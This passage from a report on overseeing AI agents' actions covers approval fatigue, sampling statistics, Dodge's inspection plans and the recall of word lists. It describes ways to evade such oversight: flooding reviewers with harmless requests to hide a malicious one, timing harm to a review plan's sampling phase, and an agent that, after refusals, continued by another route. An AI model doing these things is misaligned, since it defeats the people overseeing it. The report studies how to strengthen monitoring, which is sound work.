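The best shares are high because Turan labelled two thirds of the actions in the set as dangerous. Where harmful actions are rare, the best share would presumably be much smaller, provided the screen can identify which actions are risky.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones that also need approval. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25 and a screen that escalated 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. With a screen that escalated 26% of routine actions, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

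No people took part in any of this. Turan assumes that the reviewer's attention declines, and acknowledges that this assumption largely produces the conclusion that escalating everything is worse. Anthropic's tester study provides some human evidence for the decline, but contradicts Turan's assumption that reviewers start at 100%. The testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh. Limiting the number of requests would probably have helped them, but not enough to make them good reviewers.

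Turan also examined whether reviewers would agree on what counts as risky, using an AI model to play a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The three labelled the 125 actions as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They called between 45 and 87 of the actions safe. The kappa depends on how Turan described the parts as well as on how hard the actions were to judge, so an organisation can't use it to predict how often its own staff would disagree. The result does suggest that some approvals that look like lapses come from differences in tolerance for risk, which more rest would not change.

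### How people decide on a request

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, late 2026) reports interviews with 18 software developers and a survey of 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose several answers). Many look at only one part of a request, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

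Their attention depends on what the agent wants to do. About three quarters (76.6%) look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. They relax when the agent can only read files or works in an isolated environment. Most say they would never allow access to sensitive data (61.7%) or control of the whole computer (56.1%). This is a sensible way to ration attention, similar to the risk-based choices that compliance departments make. It works less well when a harmful request looks routine, as when an agent asks to cancel a job that turns out to belong to someone else.

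People check less carefully after many similar requests or when they are in a hurry. A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate because it is self-reported. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and that this defeated the purpose of using an agent. A third interviewee said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and read nothing before shipping it.

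Approvers also can't always tell whether an agent has respected a refusal. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. An approver who refuses one command may have meant to rule out everything that would have the same effect, but the agent can't know this from a yes-or-no answer.

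Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still approve actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, which was not significantly different from the 67% among the rest.

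Reviewing an agent's code is different from approving its actions. A reviewer can find programming errors in the finished code, but the code may not show that the agent deleted a file or read a password while writing it. An organisation that cites its strict code review as proof that people supervise its agents may have nobody looking closely at what the agents do.

Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after they adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make anyone careless, and developers who know more may feel able to judge which requests are safe to approve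 without close review. But the result gives little support to the idea that warning staff about incidents will make them review requests more carefully. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more requests unread, so requests from the most autonomous agents may get the least scrutiny.

Both surveys recruited volunteers and relied on self-reports, so they are better evidence of how people think about prompts than of how many dangerous prompts they would reject. Nearly half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents believed they read requests carefully, and Anthropic's testers might have said the same.

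### When approval works

For advance approval to work, the reviewer must be able to tell from the request what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents' handling of files and traced 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command carries out whatever instructions that file contains, so the user can't judge it from the prompt alone.

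The organisation can make errors easier to spot by changing how it designs the request. If the online shop's software asks a reviewer to approve "refund, order 4471, $800", the reviewer has to look up the order to see the problem. If it shows the $800 beside the $80 the customer paid, the reviewer can notice the error in a second. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line comparisons of a file before and after a change, less often approved four of the more dangerous types of action without close review. This may be because careful people are more likely to read diffs, but a diff also gives reviewers something definite to check.

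Requests also have to be few, though none of these studies shows how many a person can handle well. A company can reduce the number by asking only about actions that nobody can undo. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, the company with 100,000 actions a day would have 800 requests, or 80 for each of its ten reviewers. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer could spend six minutes on each request, compared with about a minute and a half for someone who examines 300. But after 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers refused only one dangerous command in 20, so the company would be wise to spread the 80 requests out and test whether its reviewers stay alert.

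Six minutes of review does little good if the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied a good deal, so a manager could not have judged how well they were doing from their activity or their confidence. The principals at new brokerage firms may have been in a similar position when they approved advertisements that FINRA later faulted.

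The person who approves an action should know the system or the customer it affects. An engineer who runs a database is more likely to recognise a dangerous change to it than a general reviewer with a queue of requests from 20 departments. But the engineer also has other work, and will check requests less carefully if the organisation expects them to fit approvals in between meetings.

In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, and that the classifier could not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In August, after the tester study, Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The 13.6% figure doesn't contradict this advice, because it measures how people unfamiliar with a codebase answered one prompt among many. An engineer deciding on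 a single change to a familiar database might do far better.

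## How much can a sample of past actions reveal?

If the company with 100,000 actions a day reviews a sample of its log, its ten reviewers can read only 3,000 entries and will never see most harmful actions. How much the company learns depends mainly on how often the same kind of harm recurs.

### The chance of finding at least one

Suppose the company selects actions at random, and each has the same chance, *f*, of entering the sample. Any one harmful action stays out with probability 1 − f. If the company selects each action independently, all *k* harmful actions stay out with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance that the sample includes at least one is therefore

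1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

In the running example, f is 3% and k is 10. Since 0.97¹⁰ is about 0.74, the sample includes at least one harmful action on about 26% of days. On average it includes 0.3 harmful actions a day, or about 110 among the 3,650 actions sampled in a year.

If one of the day's actions is a disaster, such as deleting the customer database, the sample has only a 3% chance of including it. A fault that repeats is much easier to find. Suppose a software update makes an agent pay 100 refunds twice in one day. The chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so it has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

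| Share of actions sampled | Harm happens once | Harm happens 10 times | Harm happens 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore much better at finding patterns than single events. One sampled case may be enough to expose a pattern, because the company can then search the log for every other order with two refunds. But at a 3% sampling rate, a recurring fault will on average already have happened about 33 times (1/f) by the time the sample first includes it.

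To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten harmful actions each day, the company would have to sample about 26% of actions, which would take 87 reviewers.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful action they read. If they recognise 60%, the share that participants in Yan's experiment blocked, the effective sampling rate falls from 3% to 1.8%. The chance of finding at least one harmful action falls from 26% to 17% if there are ten harmful actions, and from 95% to 84% if there are 100. These lower figures still assume that reviewers have an independent 60% chance of recognising each harmful action they read. If nobody on the team understands why a kind of database change is dangerous, they could read 50 examples and pass them all.

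The chance of finding harm also depends on whether the company samples single actions or whole sessions. Suppose all ten harmful actions occur in one session. A 3% sample of actions has a 26% chance of including at least one of them, while a 3% sample of sessions has a 3% chance of including all ten. Both samples include an average of 0.3 harmful actions a day. Reviewers may recognise more harm when they read whole sessions, since a deletion can look harmless without the request that led to it, but they will find harmful actions on far fewer days.

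### The rule of three

The company's reviewers find nothing harmful on about three days in four. On those days, they can put an upper limit on how common harmful actions are, but they can't conclude that none occurred.

If a share *p* of all actions is harmful, a random sample of *n* actions contains no harmful ones with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a review of *n* random actions finds no harmful ones, the harmful share is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% confidence level means that if the true share were 3/*n* or higher, a sample of that size would contain no harmful actions at most 5% of the time.

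After 3,000 clean reviews, the company can say that fewer than about one action in 1,000 is harmful. That would still allow up to 100 harmful actions a day, ten times the true number. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 clean reviews, or ten days' work. It probably wouldn't get them, because at the true rate of one in 10,000, a sample that large has only a 5% chance of containing no harmful actions.

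The rule holds only for a random sample of the actions it describes, so finding no harm in customer emails is not evidence that database commands are safe. The company must also decide the number of reviews beforehand, because someone could pick out a long run of harmless actions from nearly any log. Reviewers must be able to recognise harmful actions. If they catch only 60% of them, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n. If the company changes the agents' model or instructions on the sixth day, its earlier reviews apply only to the old version.

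The limit rises to about 4.7/n if reviewers find one failure in n reviews, and to about 6.3/n if they find two. The same arithmetic applies when a firm estimates its elusion rate from a random sample of the messages that a lexicon did not flag.

Dividing the sample weakens the conclusion about each part. If the 3,000 reviews are split equally among 30 agents, each agent gets 100. A clean result then shows only that each agent's rate is below 3%, although the limit for all 30 together is still 0.1%.

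### Wilson-Davis and its 100 emails

FINRA has penalised firms for sampling too little, without saying how much would have been enough. In April 2019, the brokerage firm Wilson-Davis accepted a censure and a $32,500 fine without admitting or denying FINRA's findings. FINRA (2019) found that the emails the firm reviewed at random were not a reasonable amount of its electronic communications. The fine was not for the small sample alone, because FINRA also found that the firm had no written procedures for the review and that its list of search terms was too limited.

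According to BrokeAndBroker's *Sonny Corleone At the Toll Booth* (2019), a critical blog post that quotes the settlement, the firm's president read 100 randomly selected emails every other week from January to August 2013, and in the weeks between read emails that contained a word or phrase from a list. The firm had about 36 brokers and traded mostly low-priced securities. FINRA also objected that the firm chose the sample without considering which people, branches or departments had produced the emails.

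The settlement doesn't give the number of emails the firm handled. Suppose each of its 36 brokers sent or received 50 a day, for a total of 18,000 over ten working days. A sample of 100 would then be 0.56% of the total. If one broker had sent 20 misleading emails in that time, the president would have had about an 11% chance of reading at least one. If the sample was random and the brokers were equally busy, about two of them would have had no email in it.

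Bill Singer of BrokeAndBroker accepts that FINRA could fault the missing procedures but finds its case about the sample too conjectural. He asks how many emails a firm with 36 brokers should have read, and how often. In its 2007 guidance, FINRA asks only for a reasonable amount, which Singer calls circular.

A firm could answer the question by deciding what it wants to find. For a 90% chance of reading at least one of those 20 misleading emails, Wilson-Davis would have needed to sample about 11% of the total. That is roughly 1,960 emails a fortnight, or 33 hours of reading at a minute each. The firm might reasonably have chosen a less demanding target, and it could then have explained to FINRA what its sample could detect and why that was enough.

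In another case, FINRA fined a firm $45,000 for inadequate email review. According to Vigilant (2024), a compliance consultancy, the firm had apparently reviewed only 0.26% of its emails over about four years. A random sample of that size would have a 23% chance of including at least one instance of a fault that occurred 100 times.

The chance of catching a particular broker's 20 emails depends on the share of emails the firm reads, but the rule of three depends on how many it reads. If the firm reads 100 emails and finds no violations, the rule puts the violation rate below about 3%, whether the firm sent 10,000 emails or a million.

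### Reviewing risky actions more often

The company can find far more harmful actions with the same ten reviewers if it knows where harm is likely and samples riskier actions at a higher rate. Statisticians call the groups it samples at different rates strata.

Suppose 4,000 of the day's actions are high-risk (payments, deletions or changes to live systems), and these include six of the ten harmful actions. The other 96,000 are routine and include four. The company reviews 2,000 of the high-risk actions, or half of them, and 1,000 of the routine ones, or one in 96. On average, the reviewers find three harmful actions a day in the high-risk group and 0.04 in the routine group. That is about ten times as many as they would find in a simple random sample of the same size, and they find at least one on more than 98% of days.

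The company can no longer estimate its overall rate of harmful actions directly from what the reviewers find. Over 24 days, the reviewers would find an average of 72 harmful actions in the high-risk group and one in the routine group. That is 73 in 72,000 reviews, or about one in 1,000, which is ten times the true rate.

To correct this, the company divides each find by its chance of selection. A harmful action in the high-risk group had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so it counts as two. One in the routine group had a 1 in 96 chance, so it counts as 96. The estimated total is

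72 × 2 + 1 × 96 = 240,

which is the true number for 24 days at ten a day.

The estimate is right on average, but it depends heavily on the few problems reviewers find in the routine group. There is a 37% chance that they find none, in which case the estimate falls to 144. If they find two, it rises to 336. The company should report the estimate with a wide margin of error, and it shouldn't treat a jump from 144 to 240 as evidence that its agents have become worse.

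Finding the most harm requires a different sample from measuring harm most accurately. The table compares three ways to divide 3,000 daily reviews. The typical error is the standard deviation of the 24-day estimate when the true total is 240.

| Aim | High-risk reviews | Routine reviews | Harmful actions found per day | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 120 | about 2,880 | 0.3 | 88 |
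| Find more harm | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 96 |
| Estimate the total well | 600 | 2,400 | 1.0 | 68 |

The sample that finds ten times as much harm gives a slightly worse estimate than a simple random sample. To get the best estimate of a rare harm, the company would divide its reviews in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the square root of its rate of harm. In this example, that puts four fifths of the reviews in the routine group. The company wouldn't know the rates at the start, but it could estimate them roughly from a few weeks of results.

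### Why some review must stay random

If the company spent all 3,000 reviews on the high-risk group, it would find 4.5 harmful actions a day instead of three, but it would learn nothing about the other 96,000 actions. No weighting can correct for this, because the sample would never include any of those actions.

Suppose an agent starts sending 500 delivery notices a day to the wrong customers, and the company has classed these notices as routine. If the company reads only high-risk actions, it won't learn of the error until customers complain. If it also reads 1,000 routine actions chosen at random, it has a 99.5% chance of reading at least one misdirected notice on the first day.

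A company that keeps moving reviews to where it last found harm has a similar problem. It finds more harm there partly because it looks there more, and it learns less about everything else. Random review of routine actions also makes it harder for a dishonest broker, or someone manipulating an agent, to avoid scrutiny by choosing a kind of action that nobody checks. NASD provided similar protection by requiring reviewers to read some of every broker's correspondence.

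### Risk-aware selection in agent tests

A test of AI agents shows how much risk-based selection can gain when failures are common. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) used 824 recorded trials of an agent running OpenAI's older GPT-4o model on 70 simulated airline tasks, such as booking a flight or changing a passenger's details. The agent attempted each task between 6 and 17 times. The researchers replayed the records to see which failures different selection methods would have found.

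Each failure received a score based on its potential impact. A failure counted for five points if the task called for an irreversible action, and one point if the agent only had to look something up. Failures on tasks that changed a booking counted for three or four points, depending on whether the task involved a payment or a confirmation.

Their method estimates how often each task fails and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. Before each trial, it draws a plausible failure rate for every task, multiplies it by the impact score and runs the task with the highest result. A task with few trials has an uncertain failure rate, so the method sometimes draws a high rate for it and runs it again. The method also uses features of each task, such as whether it involves payment, to predict failures before the task has run.

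With 50 trials, the risk-aware method found failures worth 215 points. Uniform selection, which took the tasks in turn, found 62 points' worth. Someone who knew every result in advance could have found 250, so the two methods reached 86% and 25% of the maximum. All the failures in the records were worth 1,057 points, of which the risk-aware method found about 20%.

A simpler rule achieved most of the gain, reaching 82%. It usually picked the task with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, and one time in ten it picked at random. The advantage over uniform selection shrank as the number of trials grew. With 700 trials, uniform selection reached 81% and the risk-aware methods nearly 100%.

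These were evaluation runs, and a company reviewing a log of past actions would probably gain less. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury could rerun a failed task, but a reviewer can't repeat a payment to see whether it goes wrong again and can only look for similar payments. About four in ten of the recorded trials were failures, which quickly gave the method evidence of where to look. In the running example, only one action in 10,000 is harmful, so 50 random reviews would almost always find no harm. The company would have to rely mainly on its prior judgment of which actions could do the most damage.

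Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a task with few trials as safe, because it is unexamined. They add that a poor impact score could steer trials away from the failures that matter most. A company could guard against both problems by keeping part of its sample random.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

So far the sampling rates have been fixed. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a statistician at Bell Telephone, published a plan in which the amount of inspection depends on recent results. He designed it for factories, where items come off a production line one after another. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out the steps:

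1. Inspect every item until *i* items in a row are free of defects.
2. Then inspect only a fraction *f* of items, chosen without bias.
3. When an inspected item is defective, return to step 1.

If each item is defective with probability *p*, the average share of items that inspectors examine in the long run is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ).

The formula comes from the average length of each phase. Full inspection lasts an average of (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ) / (p(1 − p)ⁱ) items, and inspectors examine all of them. Sampling lasts an average of 1/(fp) items, of which they examine a fraction f. F is the number of items examined in both phases divided by the total number of items in both phases.

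Suppose the company sets i at 1,000 and f at 2%. At the usual rate of ten harmful actions a day, the sampling phase lasts an average of 500,000 actions, or five days. When the reviewers find a harmful action, they examine about 1,050 actions on average to get 1,000 clean ones in a row. The table shows the average amount of review at this rate and at two higher ones.

| Harmful actions per day | Share reviewed | Actions reviewed per day | Reviewers needed |
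|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 2,200 | 8 |
| 100 | 5.3% | 5,300 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 99,800 | 333 |

In simulations with defect rates between 0.5% and 5%, Mayureesawan found that the formula for the share inspected was very accurate for runs of at least 2,000 items. At the company's much lower rate of harm, one cycle of the plan takes about five days, so the share reviewed on any single day could be far from the average.

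While the rate of harm stays constant, the plan finds no more harmful actions than a simple random sample of the same average size. It has an advantage when the rate changes. If an update suddenly makes 1% of actions harmful, the 2% sample has a 95% chance of including a harmful one within about 15,000 actions, or 3.6 hours if the agents work around the clock. The company then reviews nearly everything until the fault is gone.

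For any i and f, Dodge could also calculate the highest average share of items that would still be defective after inspection, whatever the original defect rate. With i at 1,000 and f at 2%, that limit is about 0.21%, reached when about 0.31% of items are defective before inspection. If defects are rare, few get through because there are few to begin with, and if they are common, the inspectors examine nearly everything and remove them.

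A limit of 0.21% would allow the company 213 harmful actions a day, far more than the ten it normally has. To guarantee no more than ten, it would need about 21,300 clean actions in a row before it could start sampling. It would then have to review about 15% of all actions, which would take 49 reviewers.

### What the plan assumes

Dodge assumed that inspectors make no errors and replace every defective item they find with a good one. A factory can often do this before it ships anything, but a company that reads its agents' log afterwards often can't undo a harmful action. The limit on what gets through therefore applies only to harm that reviewers can stop or reverse.

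He also assumed that the process was in "statistical control." *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines this to mean that every item has the same probability of being defective, independent of the other items. AI agents can easily violate both conditions. One bad instruction can cause hundreds of identical mistakes in an hour, then none once someone corrects it.

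*A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proved that the plan still limits the average share of defects without this assumption, but the limit rises to (1 − f)/(1 + if). For the company's settings, that is 4.7%, or 22 times the original limit. To reach it, an adversary would have to know which phase the plan was in. The adversary would make every action harmful during sampling, so that on average 49 got through before the reviewers caught the 50th, and then make the next 1,000 harmless. That gives 49 uncaught harmful actions in every 1,050.

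Hryniewicz notes that critics consider this case hardly realistic because it takes an all-knowing "evil demon" to bring it about. But a person who works alongside the reviewers might know almost enough to do so, because the switch to full review is hard to hide. The company can make the switch harder to notice by not announcing which phase it is in.

Other statisticians designed plans that didn't need a stable process. *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (Girshick, 1948) describes one that the US Census Bureau used to control clerical errors in coding and punching cards. An inspector checks one randomly chosen item from each group of *k* until they have found *m* errors. If that takes at least *N* checks, the inspector starts again with a new count. If it takes *n* checks, fewer than *N*, the inspector examines every item in the next *N* − *n* groups before starting again.

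The average share of errors left can't exceed ((k − 1)/k) × (m/N), however the errors occur. With groups of 50 (k) and a limit of two errors (m) in 1,000 checks (N), that is about 0.2%, close to Dodge's figure for the company's settings. But if the company's reviewers found a second harmful action on the 400th check, they would have to examine the next 30,000 actions, which would take ten reviewers ten days. Girshick also pointed out that errors could still bunch together. A company might meet its average over the year and still miss many harmful actions in a single afternoon.

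Dodge's plan can also return to full review too readily, since a single defect triggers it. Hryniewicz describes two modifications from 1951. In one, inspectors keep sampling after a defect and return to full inspection only if they find another within a set number of items. This avoids needless disruption but reacts slowly when quality suddenly gets worse. The other adds a check of the four items immediately after the defect, and inspectors return to full inspection at once if any is bad. That check would suit agents that repeat a mistake several times in a row. It would be less useful if the log mixed the actions of hundreds of agents, because the next four entries might come from four different ones.

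All of these plans require spare reviewers. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011), an edition since replaced or withdrawn, adapted a US military standard for such plans and allowed them to be used on data and records as well as manufactured goods. It required inspection to be relatively quick and easy, with enough people and equipment near the point of inspection to inspect every item rapidly. The company's agents take 1,050 actions in about 15 minutes, but its ten reviewers need nearly three hours to examine them. The company would have to hold the agents' work during that time or let them get thousands of actions ahead of the review.

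ASTM also provided for a second inspection of items that had already passed full inspection, to check whether the inspectors were missing defects. It treated critical defects, those likely to endanger people or stop a major product from working, separately. For these, the responsible authority could require the supplier to inspect every item.

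## What do word lists and automated classifiers miss?

A program can check all 100,000 of the company's daily actions, so none goes unchecked because it fell outside a sample. The program can still fail to flag an action that it should. These misses are easy to overlook because a company that has searched its whole log may believe it has covered everything, whereas a company that reads only 3% knows that the rest is unread.

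### How firms build and tune a lexicon

A compliance department can start from the misconduct it expects and list the words people might use. For promises about returns, the list might include "guarantee", "risk-free" and "can't lose". FINRA advises firms to include industry jargon and to fit the list to their size, business, customers and locations, which may mean adding words in other languages. A firm can also reduce harmless matches by flagging combinations, such as "guarantee" and "return" in the same email.

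The firm then adds and removes terms as it learns what they catch. FINRA expects it to evaluate the list periodically, even if a vendor supplies the software, and to keep the list confidential, because a broker who knows the words can avoid them. But a broker could guess that "guarantee" is on the list and write "you'll get your 6% whatever happens" instead.

According to FINRA's 2007 guidance, the software of the time also could not read encrypted or password-protected attachments, and staff could get information past it in image files. An English word list also won't match the same promise written in Spanish. FINRA expects firms to be able to review messages in every language they use with the public. If the reviewer isn't fluent, someone other than the sender or recipient has to interpret the message.

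A firm that fixes false alarms badly can miss real violations. If its email disclaimer keeps triggering the search and the firm deletes "guarantee" from the word list, reviewers will have fewer emails to read, but the search will no longer flag a broker who guarantees a return of 6% a year.

Firms in the UK have changed their word lists as staff adopted new ways to communicate. Linklaters' *FCA finds senior managers among those breaching communication policies* summarises a review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator. Firms updated their lists to detect non-text communication and signs that staff were moving a conversation to a channel the firm doesn't record. They also added natural language processing, which analyses more than whether a message contains a listed word.

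Tuning a word list can look more successful than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, the list flagged 80, of which 32 broke the rules, and missed another eight that did. Suppose the firm removes the loosest terms and the list now flags 30 messages, of which 20 break the rules. Precision rises from 40% to 67%, and reviewers have 50 fewer messages to read, but recall falls from 80% to 50%. The firm will notice the shorter queue, but not the 12 extra misses unless someone reads messages the list didn't flag.

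### The Raymond James case

In 2017 FINRA fined the brokerage firm Raymond James Financial Services $2 million over its email surveillance. FINRA found that over nine years the firm had concentrated on reducing false positives and had not periodically tested whether its word list worked. The list was not reasonably designed to detect some kinds of misconduct that the firm should have expected, partly from its own earlier disciplinary cases, and the firm did not meaningfully review millions of emails.

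Raymond James also gave too few people and resources to the team that read the flagged emails, even as email volume grew. Understaffing and a narrowly tuned word list can reinforce each other, because a team that can't keep up has a reason to want fewer flags, and with fewer flags the team appears large enough.

Part of the problem was incomplete coverage rather than the choice of words. The firm left some staff who serviced customer accounts out of the surveillance, and it applied only part of its lexicon to about 1,300 brokers whose branches ran their own email servers. Those brokers were roughly a fifth of the firm's total, which The DI Wire's *FINRA Fines Raymond James $2 Million for “Flawed” Email Surveillance* puts at 6,100.

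FINRA faulted Raymond James for creating an unreasonable risk that misconduct would go undetected, but did not state in its announcement how many violations the firm missed. Raymond James neither admitted nor denied the findings, but agreed to search its past emails for violations, choosing what to examine according to risk.

### A search that found 20%

Some of the best measurements of what a word search misses come from lawsuits, where lawyers have to find the documents on a subject among many thousands. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) tested IBM's STAIRS search software on just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that a company's lawyers were using to defend a large case.

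The two main defence lawyers made 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned each request into a search. The lawyers judged the results and asked for more searching until they stated in writing that the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then measured the results of 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their methods.

On average, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one request exceeded the 75% the lawyers required. Precision averaged 79%, so most of what the lawyers read was relevant. Blair and Maron checked whether the lawyers had mistaken high precision for high recall, but the searches that satisfied the lawyers at the first attempt were not significantly more precise than the rest. The lawyers had seen only the documents the searches found, and they could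 not remember everything else in 350,000 pages.

True recall may be even lower than 20%. Fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to most requests, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be very large to measure recall well. Blair and Maron instead sampled parts of the collection where they expected to find missed documents, so their estimate leaves out any relevant documents elsewhere.

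The searches failed mainly because people described the same thing in different words. The lawsuit concerned an accident, but many relevant documents called it an "event", a "problem" or a "difficulty". People who were involved, and perhaps to blame, tended to use the milder terms. The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. For one request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron found 26 more that led to further relevant documents. A misspelling such as "guage" could also keep a search from finding a document.

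Narrowing the searches made matters worse. Some words would have retrieved more than 10,000 documents on their own, so the searchers required several words to appear together. Blair and Maron show the cost with an example. Suppose a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of a word, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. A search for that word finds the document with probability 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. If the corresponding chances for a second word are 50% and 60%, a search that requires both words finds it with probability

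0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126,

or about 13%, if the chances are independent. With five required words and a 70% chance at every step, the figure is below 3%.

It made little difference who did the searching. When a lawyer personally repeated five of the searches, average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The computer scientist Gerard Salton had reported much better results in 1970, but on a far smaller collection. Salton (1986) replied that STAIRS could have weighted search terms better, though he accepted that it was typical of text search systems at the time.

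A compliance lexicon probably would not have the same recall. It usually flags a message that contains any one of many terms, so it should miss less than a search that requires five. But it could also miss more, because a broker who breaks the rules has a reason to evade the search, and most of the people who wrote the documents in the lawsuit probably did not. The lawyers' mistake about their own results is more likely to carry over, since a compliance team also sees mainly what its search finds.

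### People and machines in later document searches

Having people read every document is also unreliable. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared manual reviewers with two teams that used software to help select documents. The software-assisted teams did better on measures that combined recall and precision. According to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, the manual reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents, mostly through plain error rather than because relevance was debatable.

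Fifteen years later, the same two researchers reported the range of the assisted teams' results in the earlier test, which used 569,034 emails. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026), the results range from 67.3% precision with 86.5% recall to 88.4% precision with 69.2% recall. These are far better than the lawyers' results with STAIRS, although the documents and subjects were different.

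A new paper re-examines a comparison by the law firm Redgrave of two products from the software company Relativity. One uses generative AI to label documents according to written instructions, and the other is an older machine-learning tool that learns from reviewers' decisions. Redgrave ran both on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. An expert then reviewed a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. Redgrave reported recall of 87.7% for the generative tool and 64.4% for the older one.

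Cormack and Grossman found that Redgrave had compared two different tasks. A document selected by the older tool counted only if contract lawyers also judged it relevant, while the generative tool's choices counted without that check. Once both tools did the same task, the generative tool's advantage disappeared.

| Who made the final decision | Recall, generative tool | Recall, older tool |
|---|---|---|
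| Contract lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97.2% |

The older tool reached 97.2%, but to do so it put forward 34,409 of the 45,004 documents for review. Cormack and Grossman also report that another method, which learned from 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, roughly matched the generative tool and ran quickly and cheaply on ordinary computers. They developed that method, and the comparison is based on one case.

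The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so any process that needed their agreement could find at most about 66% of them. A compliance team that reads the messages that a lexicon flags limits detection in the same way. It removes false alarms, but it can't recover messages the lexicon missed, and it will wrongly clear some that the lexicon caught.

The expert might also have been wrong. Cormack and Grossman measured agreement by dividing the number of documents both reviewers called relevant by the number that at least one of them did. The expert and the contract lawyers scored 0.32, where 1 is complete agreement. Other professional reviewers had scored between 0.16 and 0.35, and even an expert judging the same documents twice had scored only 0.60 to 0.81. A recall figure therefore depends on whose judgment the researchers treat as correct.

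### Language models on financial records

The FCA's *Composing the future* welcomes language models in market surveillance if firms maintain governance, oversight and testing, and it holds firms responsible for how the models behave. Researchers have recently tested models on related tasks, but not on brokers' private messages to clients.

*PumpSense* (2026) comes closest. It detects messages that coordinate pump-and-dump schemes, in which a group drives up a cryptocurrency's price to sell it to latecomers. Its data came from 39 public Telegram groups whose organisers announced the schemes in advance. A broker trying to deceive a client would be much less open about it.

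*ReguSim* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a marked record in simulated trading data was part of a manipulation. It scored them by F1, a combination of precision and recall that reaches 100% only if both do. Anthropic's Claude Fable had the highest score of any language model on three kinds of manipulation: 83.5% on spoofing (placing orders with no intention of filling them), 80.0% on churning (trading a client's account too often to earn commission), and 73.4% on wash trading (trading with oneself to create false activity). Models scored lower when neutral labels replaced names that hinted at a trader's role, and real records seldom contain such hints.

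Banks also screen customers' names against sanctions lists, which produces many false matches. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), by a bank employee, tested whether models that a bank can run on its own computers could clear them. The models left far less work for human reviewers than a fixed rule did, but let through about 2% of the listed people whom the rule had escalated. They had at first passed a safety test only because of an error in the data, which the author discovered by running the rule on the same cases. The author recommends that people review the alerts a model clears, since they will review the ones it escalates anyway.

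### How auto mode judges an action

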